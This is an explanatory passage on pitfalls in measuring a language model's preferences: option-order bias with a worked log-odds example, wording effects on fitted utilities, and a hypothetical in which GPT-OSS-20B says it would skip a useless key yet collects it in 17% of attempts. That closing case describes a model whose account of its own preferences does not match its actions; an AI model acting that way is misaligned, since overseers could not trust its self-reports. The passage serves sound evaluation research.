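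The order of the options can distort such a measurement. Suppose a model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing a paperclip over a human would be 1 if order had no effect, but coming first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. The model then chooses the paperclip 98% of the time when the paperclip comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who averages these percentages gets 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2, and may conclude that the model is almost indifferent. Averaging the log-odds, 4 and −2, gives the correct value of 1.

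Listing the outcomes in only one order can be worse. If a questionnaire always lists outcomes alphabetically and a model always chooses the first, the model's answers form a perfectly consistent ranking. The model would get a perfect score on a test that checks only the direction of preferences, although it has no preference between the outcomes. Reversing the order of the outcomes in each question would reveal the problem.

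The utilities fitted to a language model's choices may depend on how the outcomes are worded. "Two hundred of six hundred people survive" and "four hundred of six hundred people die" describe the same outcome. If a model ranks them differently against a third option, the fitted utilities apply to the sentences rather than to the outcome they describe. An experimenter can test for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and checking whether their utilities stay the same.

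Even stable answers may not predict what the model does. It may have learned what an assistant should say about its preferences from some training examples and how to act from others. An experimenter could test this with the grids that contain keys by asking GPT-OSS-20B whether it would rather collect a useless key or go straight to the goal, with the options in both orders and in several wordings. If it consistently answered that it would go straight to the goal but still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, the utilities fitted to its answers would not describe its policy in the grid.
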